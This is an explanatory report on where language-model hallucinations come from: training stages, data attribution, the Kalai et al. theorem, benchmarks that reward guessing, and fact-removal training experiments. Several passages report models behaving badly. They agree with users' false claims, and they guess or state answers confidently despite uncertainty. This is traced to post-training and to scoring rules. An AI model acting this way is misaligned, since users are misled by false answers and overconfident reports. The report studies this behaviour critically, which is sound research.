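# Tracing the errors of language models: what training data and alignment methods reveal, and what secrecy hides

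## How a language model is made, and what it means to trace an error

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training has adjusted step by step. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models, and all of them sometimes produce hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines, without specifying a cause, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

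In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The answers alone don't show where the wrong dates came from. A careless web page, a batch of training examples, an instruction that the user never saw or a random draw could each have produced one, and each possibility calls for different evidence.

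### From training text to answer

Developers begin with pretraining, by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge text collection. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The text isn't labeled as true or false, so a page with a wrong birthday trains the model in the same way as a page with the right one. The collection may not contain Kalai's birthday, but the base model that pretraining produces will still assign probabilities to dates, because a date usually follows the words "was born on".

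The next stage, mid-training, is shorter and uses selected text such as mathematics, code and instructions. The term "lacks a standard definition", according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), though the stage is now routine. In Olmo 3 it used 100 billion tokens, less than two percent of the pretraining total, and the developers included instructions and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. A model can learn a false date at this stage from a set of questions and answers. It can also learn the habit of answering every question with a specific fact, well before the stages that people usually hold responsible for a chatbot's manner.

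Those later stages, called post-training or alignment training, turn the text predictor into an assistant. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. *Controllable AI* (2026) explains that SFT mostly elicits and formats abilities the model already has, and adds little new capability. If the example conversations answer every biographical question with an exact date, the model learns that pattern along with the polite tone.

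Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first builds a separate reward model that predicts human judgements, then trains the language model to score well on it. Both methods move the model towards answers that a judge prefers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, concludes that the stage "shapes taste well and correctness poorly". The birthday example makes this plausible, because a rater who cannot check the date may well prefer a definite answer to an admission of ignorance.

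In reinforcement learning proper, the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes similar answers more or less likely depending on that score. The score can come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training can reinforce only answers the model produces, so it can make a guessed date more frequent only after the model has guessed it. A check that gives a point for the right date and nothing for "I don't know" encourages guessing, and this incentive is one half of Kalai and colleagues' statistical account of hallucination.

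After training, the weights no longer change, but the answer still depends on the text around the question. A chatbot's operator usually puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Users often can't see these instructions, which might, for example, require short and definite replies. Many chatbots also search for passages that resemble the question and insert them into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model could then take the date from a page about a different Kalai, or misreport it from a page that gives it correctly. The user's wording also affects the answer, since a request for two digits, a hyphen and two more digits leaves little room to express doubt.

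The last step is the random draw. If the model gives token *i* the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the standard rule selects that token with probability

exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

where *T* is a setting named temperature. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two dates are in play and that their probabilities at *T* = 1 are 80 and 20 percent. At *T* = 2 the odds fall from four to one to two to one, and the less likely date appears in a third of all answers. Another common setting, top-p, confines the draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. Randomness accounts for DeepSeek-V3 returning three different dates. It does not account for so much of the probability lying on wrong dates to begin with, and for that one has to go back to training. Early draws also bind later ones: once the first digits are out, everything after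 them has to fit, an effect that *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) describes as snowballing.

### Kinds of error by origin

Taxonomies of hallucination often sort errors by whether they contradict the user's prompt or the outside world. Sorting errors by their origin is more useful for tracing them.

A copied error is a false statement that the model repeats from its training text. If a website wrongly gives 15 June as Kalai's birthday and the model learned the date from it, the fault lies in the data. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of causes, lists verbatim repetition of memorized text as one way training leads to confident falsehoods. A false date copied from a retrieved page looks the same to the reader, but it did not come from training, so there is no point in searching the training text for it.

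Unlike a birthday, a person's employer can change. The September 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists its authors at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds a present address at Isara Laboratories. A model whose training text ends between the two dates can only give the old employer for whoever moved. This is an outdated error, which differs from a copied one because every document behind it may have been correct when it was written.

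Other errors have no source. The model has processed many sentences in which a date follows a name, and it produces another of the same form, with a date that no document gave for Kalai. Some researchers call this confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* reserves the term for answers that are arbitrary or that contradict each other when the question is repeated, a description that fits the three birthdays well. Inconsistency is only a clue that an answer was invented, however, because a model can give the same invented date every time at a low temperature, and a model trained on several conflicting birthdays can alternate between copied ones.

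Post-training can also distort an answer that would otherwise have been right or suitably cautious. The best-known form is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* attributes to reinforcement learning from human feedback. For example, if a user writes "his birthday is in March, isn't it?", the model may confirm it even though it would have given the correct month in response to a neutral question. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes answers that are simply false from answers that conflict with information the model demonstrably holds. It makes sense to look for something that prevented the right answer only in the second case.

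A single sentence can have more than one of these origins. The model may have pieced together the digits "15-06" from what it learned in pretraining, and it may have left out "I am not sure" because it was trained on preference pairs in which the confident answer won. Tracing the error may then require two explanations, one for the content and one for the confidence.

### Three meanings of tracing

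Tracing an error means establishing what the false answer depended on, which may be a text, a stage of training, or something introduced when the model answered. This is hard because training turns text into numbers without recording which text changed which number. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) write in *Tracing the Data Trail* that model parameters "do not link back to the training data by default". An investigator has to reconstruct the connection afterwards, and people who say they have done so may have answered any of three different questions.

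**Does similar text exist in the training data?** *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports the statement. It lists tests of varying strictness: the source may need to contain the same words, a valid paraphrase, or text from which the statement follows. Corroborative sources may be inside or outside the training data, and they are the same whichever model produced the statement, so finding one doesn't show that it influenced the model. A page that gives Kalai's birthday as 15 June might have had no effect on the model, which could have arrived at the same digits by chance. Finding only the string "15-06" is even weaker evidence, since it must occur in many documents unrelated to Kalai.

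**Would the output change without that text?** Here the question is causal, and Worledge and colleagues speak of contributive attribution. Let *P<sub>D</sub>*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model with training data *D* gives answer *y* to question *x*. The effect of a set of documents *S* is then

*P<sub>D</sub>*(*y* | *x*) − *P<sub>D∖S</sub>*(*y* | *x*),

where *D∖S* is the same data without *S*, and where one averages over several training runs because each run involves chance. A retraining test measures this difference directly, by removing the documents and training again. An influence function estimates it without the second training run. Any method that ranks training examples by their contribution goes under the name of training data attribution.

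A change in the model's answer counts only if the claim changes. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. A document contributed to that answer if removing it turns the answer into "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the answer becomes 3,475,000 meters, which is the same claim. The formula also has to allow for sets of documents, because when ten websites repeat one wrong birthday, deleting any single site may leave the answer unchanged even though the ten together caused it.

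A text may resemble a model's statement without having influenced it. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), who work with models for tables of data, stress in *From Behavior to Provenance* that a record of where training data came from is not evidence of what the data did. A text can also cause a statement that it does not support. *ContextCite* (2024) notes that when a model misreads a correct passage in its prompt, a search for supporting text finds nothing, but a causal method can still lead to the passage. The same holds for training text. Pages full of other people's birthdays may do more to produce a false birthday for Kalai than any page about Kalai.

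**Which stage of training caused the false answer?** The answer is a stage such as pretraining or DPO, and the error may not trace to any single document. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and testing them with the same question can show when the false answer first appears. But each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) explains that a single training sequence therefore cannot separate what a stage added from what it inherited. A clean comparison needs several models that went through the stages in different combinations. Suppose the base model spreads its probability over many dates and the finished assistant confidently gives one. Post-training produced the confidence, but only by working on guesses the model had already learned in pretraining.

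Reinforcement learning complicates tracing because the model trains on answers it generates during the run, which no outside document contains. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) examined training runs whose logs held only hashes of those answers, short codes from which nobody can recover the text. When developers keep only hashes, part of the evidence is gone once the run ends.

### Levels of access

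What the developer has shared determines which of these questions an investigator can pursue. Each level in the table includes the ones above it.

| Access | What the investigator has | Question it lets one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Prompts and answers | Does the error recur, and does it depend on the wording? |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token and of its main rivals | Did the model strongly favour one wrong date, or spread its probability over many? |
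| Weights | A copy of the model to run, inspect and train further | Which internal computations produce the date? |
| Weights plus data | The text used in the training stages | Does the false date, or text like it, occur there, and which documents probably contributed? |
| Full training records | Code, settings, intermediate checkpoints and logs | At which stage did the error appear, and does it vanish after retraining without the suspected text? |

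The literature often reduces such lists to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but uses "grey-box" inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines grey-box access as a partial view of the model's internals, including token probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the term for access to a deployed system's logs, system prompts and retrieved documents, but not the model's weights.

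Every level of the table also requires those deployment records separately. Someone with the weights and all the training data still cannot tell whether a retrieved page supplied the wrong birthday unless the operator logged the full prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the assembled prompt usually disappears with the request if nobody saves it. They also observe that the training data is the most durable evidence and often the most informative about an error's origin, but it tends to stay with the developer, where the people affected by the error cannot get it.

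Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, but its training data may remain secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The term "open source" is used more loosely. Kalai and colleagues apply it to DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public but whose training text is not. An outsider can run that model and study its computations, but cannot search its training data for a page that gives Kalai's birthday as 15 June. Some open-weight releases include the base model, which lets outsiders roughly compare the model before and after post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came without a base model.

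Fully open models are fewer. The main family is OLMo, which includes Olmo 3, and Ettinger and colleagues also count Marin and Apertus as fully open. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent one, with checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Outsiders can in principle investigate all three questions about an error in such models, though the causal one can be very expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of Olmo 3 Think 32B at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or 2.75 million dollars at two dollars per processor-hour. Hardly anyone would spend that again to trace one wrong birthday, so researchers mostly work with estimates or retrain much smaller models.

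## Theory: why false statements arise even from accurate training data

A model trained only on true sentences can still produce false ones. Kalai and colleagues proved this in their September 2025 preprint, and the version that *Nature* published in April 2026 keeps the theorem and adds experiments. The proof applies to any program that fits a probability distribution to text, whatever its architecture. Real training text also contains many falsehoods that a model can copy, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the error rate further.

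### Producing a true statement and recognizing one

The proof compares the task of producing a valid statement with that of deciding whether a given statement is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can be used as a classifier for the second task, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can accept statements with a high probability and reject those with a low one. A model that generated only true statements, and covered them well, would make a good classifier. So if no classifier could distinguish the true statements from the false ones, a model that covers the language well will generate false ones.

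A judge does better on subjects that have a pattern. Spelling has one, and models rarely misspell. OpenAI uses pet photos as a comparison. An algorithm can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm could learn to label each photo with the pet's birthday, because birthdays have no pattern.

To state the result exactly, let *X* be a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts *V* and errors *E*, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for the number of texts in each. Training text comes from a distribution *p* that gives errors no probability, so *p*(*E*) = 0. The model's own distribution is *p̂*, and its error rate is err = *p̂*(*E*), the probability that a text drawn from the model is false. In the judging task, half of the texts are valid ones drawn from *p* and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. The judge accepts a text *x* if *p̂*(*x*) is greater than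 1/|*E*|, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the probability that its verdict is wrong. Then

err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ = |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, measures miscalibration. *T* is the set of texts that the judge accepts, which are the ones the model favours, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives these texts and their share of real language.

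The judge can err by accepting a falsehood or by rejecting a truth. Each falsehood appears in the judging task with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model gives each accepted falsehood a probability above 1/|*E*|, so these mistakes add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. For rejected truths, the argument uses the total probability of all rejected texts, which is about the same under the model as in real language if δ is small. Very little of the model's share can fall on valid texts, since there are only |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must fall on errors. The two subtracted terms in the bound account for the difference between the model's total and that of real language, and for the small probability on valid texts.

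If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and we ignore for now the option of not answering, there are 365 possible statements, of which one is true and 364 are false. The model has no information about the date, so it gives each statement a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects everything, including the true date, and errs half the time. No text lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality therefore gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73 percent, which is almost equal to the model's actual error rate of 364/365, also 99.73 percent when rounded.

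### Why calibration matters

Some models never err, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that recites a randomly chosen training document each time. The first puts all its probability on a text that makes up only a small part of real language, and the second gives no probability to true statements outside its training text. Both therefore have a large δ, which makes the right-hand side of the inequality small or negative, so the theorem does not imply that they make errors.

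A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. The condition in the theorem is much weaker because it concerns only a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect pretraining to satisfy it. Pretraining minimizes the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training text. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor *s* and rescale all probabilities to add up to one again. The slope of the loss at *s* = 1 then has size δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in *s* would lower the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment and that training comes close to a minimum. Consistent with this assumption, OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and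 less so after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear once

The idea that rare facts set the floor is older than the general theorem. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered statements such as who ate which sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. No rule lets anyone work out whether such a statement is true, so a model that hasn't read it cannot know. Kalai and Vempala showed that, with a probability of at least 99 percent over the choice of training text, the hallucination rate is at least

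*MF* − miscalibration − 300 · |facts|/|possible hallucinations| − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents and *MF* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. They called these monofacts. The bound rests on a regularity assumption, which says roughly that no unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the average unseen statement. The setting is also very bare, with one statement per document, no user prompt and no way to decline.

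Facts that appear only once in a sample matter because they help estimate how much the sample has missed. Under a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, the probability that the next observation will be something new is close to the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. Suppose a small corpus mentions birthdays ten times, with five mentions of Einstein's, two of another physicist's and one each for three private citizens. Three of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so about 30 percent of further mentions from the same source should concern people whose birthdays the corpus lacks.

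The number of facts that the corpus mentions only once gives an estimate of how many it never mentions. A calibrated model goes wrong on the facts the corpus never mentions, though it may well have memorized those mentioned once.

Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples *N*. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

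err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E<sub>c</sub>*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and the minimum runs over all questions. The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and independent of each other, that each can be written in only one way, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data contains them.

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers. If the singleton rate is 20 percent and there are a billion training examples, the second term subtracts 0.55 percentage points and the third 0.50, so a perfectly calibrated model errs on at least 18.9 percent of the questions, which Kalai and colleagues round to 20. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8 percent, so the rule "hallucination rate at least equals singleton rate" holds only for very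 large collections. They also prove that some calibrated learner comes close to the minimum, with an error rate of no more than about 20 percent in the billion-example case.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on synthetic data whose true facts were all known. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the monofact rate. They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the corpus. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, as the −δ in the formula allows. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which reuses their set-up, describes the models as bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and puts the largest reduction at 40 percent. These experiments support the mathematics in a setting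 built to match it. Training experiments on real text are needed to test whether a large model behaves the same way with rare facts.

This explanation does not cover some well-known hallucinations. Country capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is practically zero, and models seldom get them wrong. Titles of books and articles also tend to appear many times, on authors' pages, in catalogues and in other people's reference lists. By the same reasoning, models should rarely invent them, yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala concluded that these errors are not statistically necessary, and suspected limits of the model itself, such as its capacity to store so many titles.

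Kalai and colleagues treat such limits as a second source of error, which they illustrate with an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so this model must continue both in the same way. If the two openings are equally common, it picks the wrong one of "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Modern models can have a similar problem with counting letters. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", probably because it receives the word as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K, and more documents about the word would hardly have helped. The company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

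### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to withhold the guesses it would make after pretraining, and many techniques already do so to some extent. Kalai and colleagues argue that the guesses survive because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point, while declining to answer has none. Under this rule, declining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

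The effect shows up in figures that OpenAI published for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 percent of the questions, answered 22 percent correctly, and answered 26 percent incorrectly. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent, got 24 percent right, and got 75 percent wrong. On a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher even though it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

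Kalai and colleagues propose to penalize mistakes and to tell the model the penalty in advance. Choose a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *q* can then expect

*q* − (1 − *q*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, and this is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should say that it doesn't know, while one that is 80 percent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would move the break-even point to two thirds. The journal version has the correct 3.) At *t* = 0 the penalty vanishes and one is back at ordinary accuracy.

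"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an honest "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

To see how scoring might affect a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice, compared its two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. Each cell in the table shows the result without the safeguard, then the result with it.

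| Model | Accuracy, scoring rule unstated | Score at a penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for every model if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it if they looked at the penalized score. The safeguard also raised the penalized score when the models had not been told of any penalty, so stating the rule does not explain the difference in this comparison. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

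The experiment shows that caution lowers a model's accuracy score. It doesn't show whether developers choose between versions of a model by accuracy, or how much of a chatbot's overconfidence comes from such choices. Reward signals that favour agreeable answers could produce some of the same overconfidence without any benchmark.

### What full disclosure would reveal

Suppose DeepSeek published all of its training text and Kalai's birthday appeared nowhere in it. DeepSeek could then truthfully say that no document was the source of the model's answer, "15 June". The model would have learned the form of such an answer from the many unrelated birthdays in the text.

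Disclosure of the training data would still let an investigator count how often the text gives the fact in question. A count of zero or one would be good evidence that the model had little basis for its answer. With more work, the investigator could estimate the singleton rate for a whole class of facts, such as the birthdays of living academics, and so predict how often the base model errs on that class. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can do either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, states that the model learned from "diverse datasets" that passed through the company's filters, which isn't enough information to count how often a fact appears.

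The confidence of the answer has a different cause. If a developer discarded a more cautious version of the model because it scored lower on accuracy, the evidence of that choice is in test results and release decisions, and even the complete training data would not contain it.

The theorem also can't be used to determine which kind of error a particular falsehood is. It gives a rate for a class of statements, assuming error-free data, but real data contains errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not be a guess, citing TruthfulQA, a test on which models repeat common human misconceptions. Searching the training text is therefore worthwhile even where the theory predicts that the search will find nothing, since only a search can rule out a copied error.

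### Are hallucinations inevitable?

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) summarizes several results that seem to go further than those of Kalai and colleagues. Xu and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues showed that no computable model can learn all truths. They used arguments from the theory of computation, related to the proof that no program can predict whether every other program will halt. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that reducing hallucination below a certain level makes a model lose much of the variety in its output.

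Kalai and colleagues reply with an example of a system that never hallucinates. It consists of a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is of limited use, but it shows that hallucination isn't inevitable. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) sensibly concludes that the substantive question is how large a class of questions a system can cover if it must never be wrong. On this reading, the impossibility results limit what a reliable system can answer.

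More seriously, the floor applies to calibrated models, and chatbots are generally not calibrated in the required sense. After post-training, δ may be large, and then the inequality guarantees no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and argue that an aligned model should be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text because it should withhold guesses that an accurate predictor of text would make. They want it to have "behavioral calibration" instead, answering when it is more than *t* sure and declining otherwise, for whatever threshold *t* the user states. The theorem by itself therefore explains only the errors of base models. Explaining a chatbot's errors also requires the argument about incentives, an empirical claim about how companies develop models, for which there is much less proof.

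Yona and colleagues raise what seems to be the strongest objection to the proposed cure: a model may know how often it is wrong without knowing on which questions. A model that is 60 percent sure of every answer, and right 60 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated. Under the rule with *t* = 0.75, it should decline every question, including those it would have answered correctly. The rule is useful only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

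The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and at 1 it separates them perfectly. Yona and colleagues found values between 0.70 and 0.85 in most published work on factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that errs on a quarter of its answers. To cut its errors to 5 percent, it had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. At 0.85 the share withheld was still about 28 percent, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or more.

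OpenAI is right that models can abstain instead of guessing, but by these figures a company that wanted few false answers would have to accept a product that refuses about half of the questions it could have answered correctly. Better scoring would make the benefit of abstaining visible, but those correct answers would still be lost. Yona and colleagues suggest that models should instead give doubtful answers and express their doubt honestly. Kalai and colleagues' three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover such answers. The figures come from a simulation and from studies of mostly older models, so the best current models could lose fewer correct answers.

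### Hallucination and abstention in 2026

Recent models still show the trade-off that the theory describes. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document of test results that accompanies a release) that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, so it would rank above Mythos 5 on accuracy alone, even though its net score (correct minus incorrect) is slightly lower.

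In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model stated an answer confidently although it was unsure. The model had some information about its own uncertainty, but its answers did not convey this to the user, which looks more like a product of post-training than a gap in knowledge. Progress has not been uniform, though. A month earlier, Anthropic had described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

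The threshold rule can be applied to figures for an earlier model in the same line, Claude Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for that model, reports that it answered 60.1 percent of a set of hard factual questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9 percent, which leaves 27.0 percent wrong. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the model scores 33 out of 100. With a penalty of 3, it scores −21, which is lower than the 0 it would get by declining every question. The model was right on only 69 percent of the questions it attempted, and according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), answering beats declining everything only if that share exceeds the threshold, which is 75 percent at a penalty of 3. The model might have declined more often if the test had stated the higher penalty.

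Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an independent benchmark launched in November 2025, covers more than 40 topics. It found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Its index runs from −100 to 100, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts a refusal as zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led with just 13 points.

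After the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it as the most accurate model, with 57 percent of questions answered correctly. The website Live in the Future gives Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate for it as 86 percent. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so GPT-5.5 answered about 37 percent of all questions wrongly and declined about 6 percent. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate in the same listing, 17 percent, though it was less accurate than GPT-5.5.

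A low hallucination rate can also be uninformative. In another listing by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. OpenAI has argued that it may be easier for a small model to recognize its limits, since a model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language. But a model that declined nearly every question would also get 1 percent, so the net score is more informative.

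This evidence concerns finished products, so it bears on the argument about incentives but does not test the theorem about base models. Checking the theorem's minimum error rate on a commercial model would require the base model and a count of the facts that appear only once in its training text, and the companies publish neither.

Scoring has begun to change, mostly in purpose-built tests. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which reports a net score and drops questions that had become too easy. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991, so there is little sign that developers have trained on the public ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses the benchmark as one of its measures of factuality, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* names FACTS as another test that accounts for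 abstention in its scoring.

None of these is among the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, and they had argued that separate hallucination tests would not be enough as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. The case of Mythos 5.1 suggests that measuring net score isn't enough either, since Anthropic tracked it and still released a model that guesses more. Better tests are also hard to write. "I don't know" is the correct answer for everyone when a fact is unknowable, but whether a model should decline a question about, say, Kalai's birthday depends on what that model has learned. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* calls this second case an open problem for benchmark design.

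## Training experiments: which data produce which false answers

The theory predicts that a base model will often give false answers about facts that its training text rarely or never mentions. Researchers can test such predictions by changing the text, training again and comparing the answers. They have to train each model at least twice, so most use models that are small by current standards. Most of their tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that stops giving a right answer usually gives a false one instead.

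### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each question in a large trivia set. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these would be the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of the questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

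Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why models do worse on questions about rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues looked at human answers to a second set of questions, people did best on the ones with the fewest documents, although they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. A famous subject is also not enough for a model to answer accurately. When the subject and answer occurred together fewer than five times, the number of documents mentioning only one of them did not predict accuracy.

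To test whether having more relevant documents in the training data makes a model more accurate, researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text. They then trained another after deleting every document that matched a sample of the test questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many matching documents before the deletion. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the original model already did badly on those. However, the deletion removed about 30 percent of C4, and the new model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall.

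*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) addresses this problem with a later design. It tests whether a model can recall in Persian what it learned from English text. The researchers remove target facts from one version of the Persian text. For a control version, they delete random sentences that don't mention the people or things in the test. Comparing the versions separates the effect of losing facts from the effect of losing text. The study also points out that experiments that remove a fact from only one language may miss that the model learned it in another.

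Extrapolating from the BLOOM family of models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. Training methods have since improved. Still, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes failures on rare facts as persistent, even though larger models do better on average.

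### Removing facts and training again

A document can contain two names without stating the fact that connects them. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33 percent of the documents contained the answer and another 27 percent contained something relevant. Searches for exact words also miss statements that use different words, so *LMEnt* (2025) provides a training corpus with labels for every mention of a person, place or thing.

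Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, measured how much a model's learning of a fact depends on documents that contain both names in that fact, such as Paris and France for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. They used early checkpoints of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each fact, they found the checkpoint at which the model first picked the right answer from a list and then kept picking it. They then repeated the training between the previous checkpoint and that one, replacing the documents that contain both names with unrelated ones and keeping everything else in the same order.

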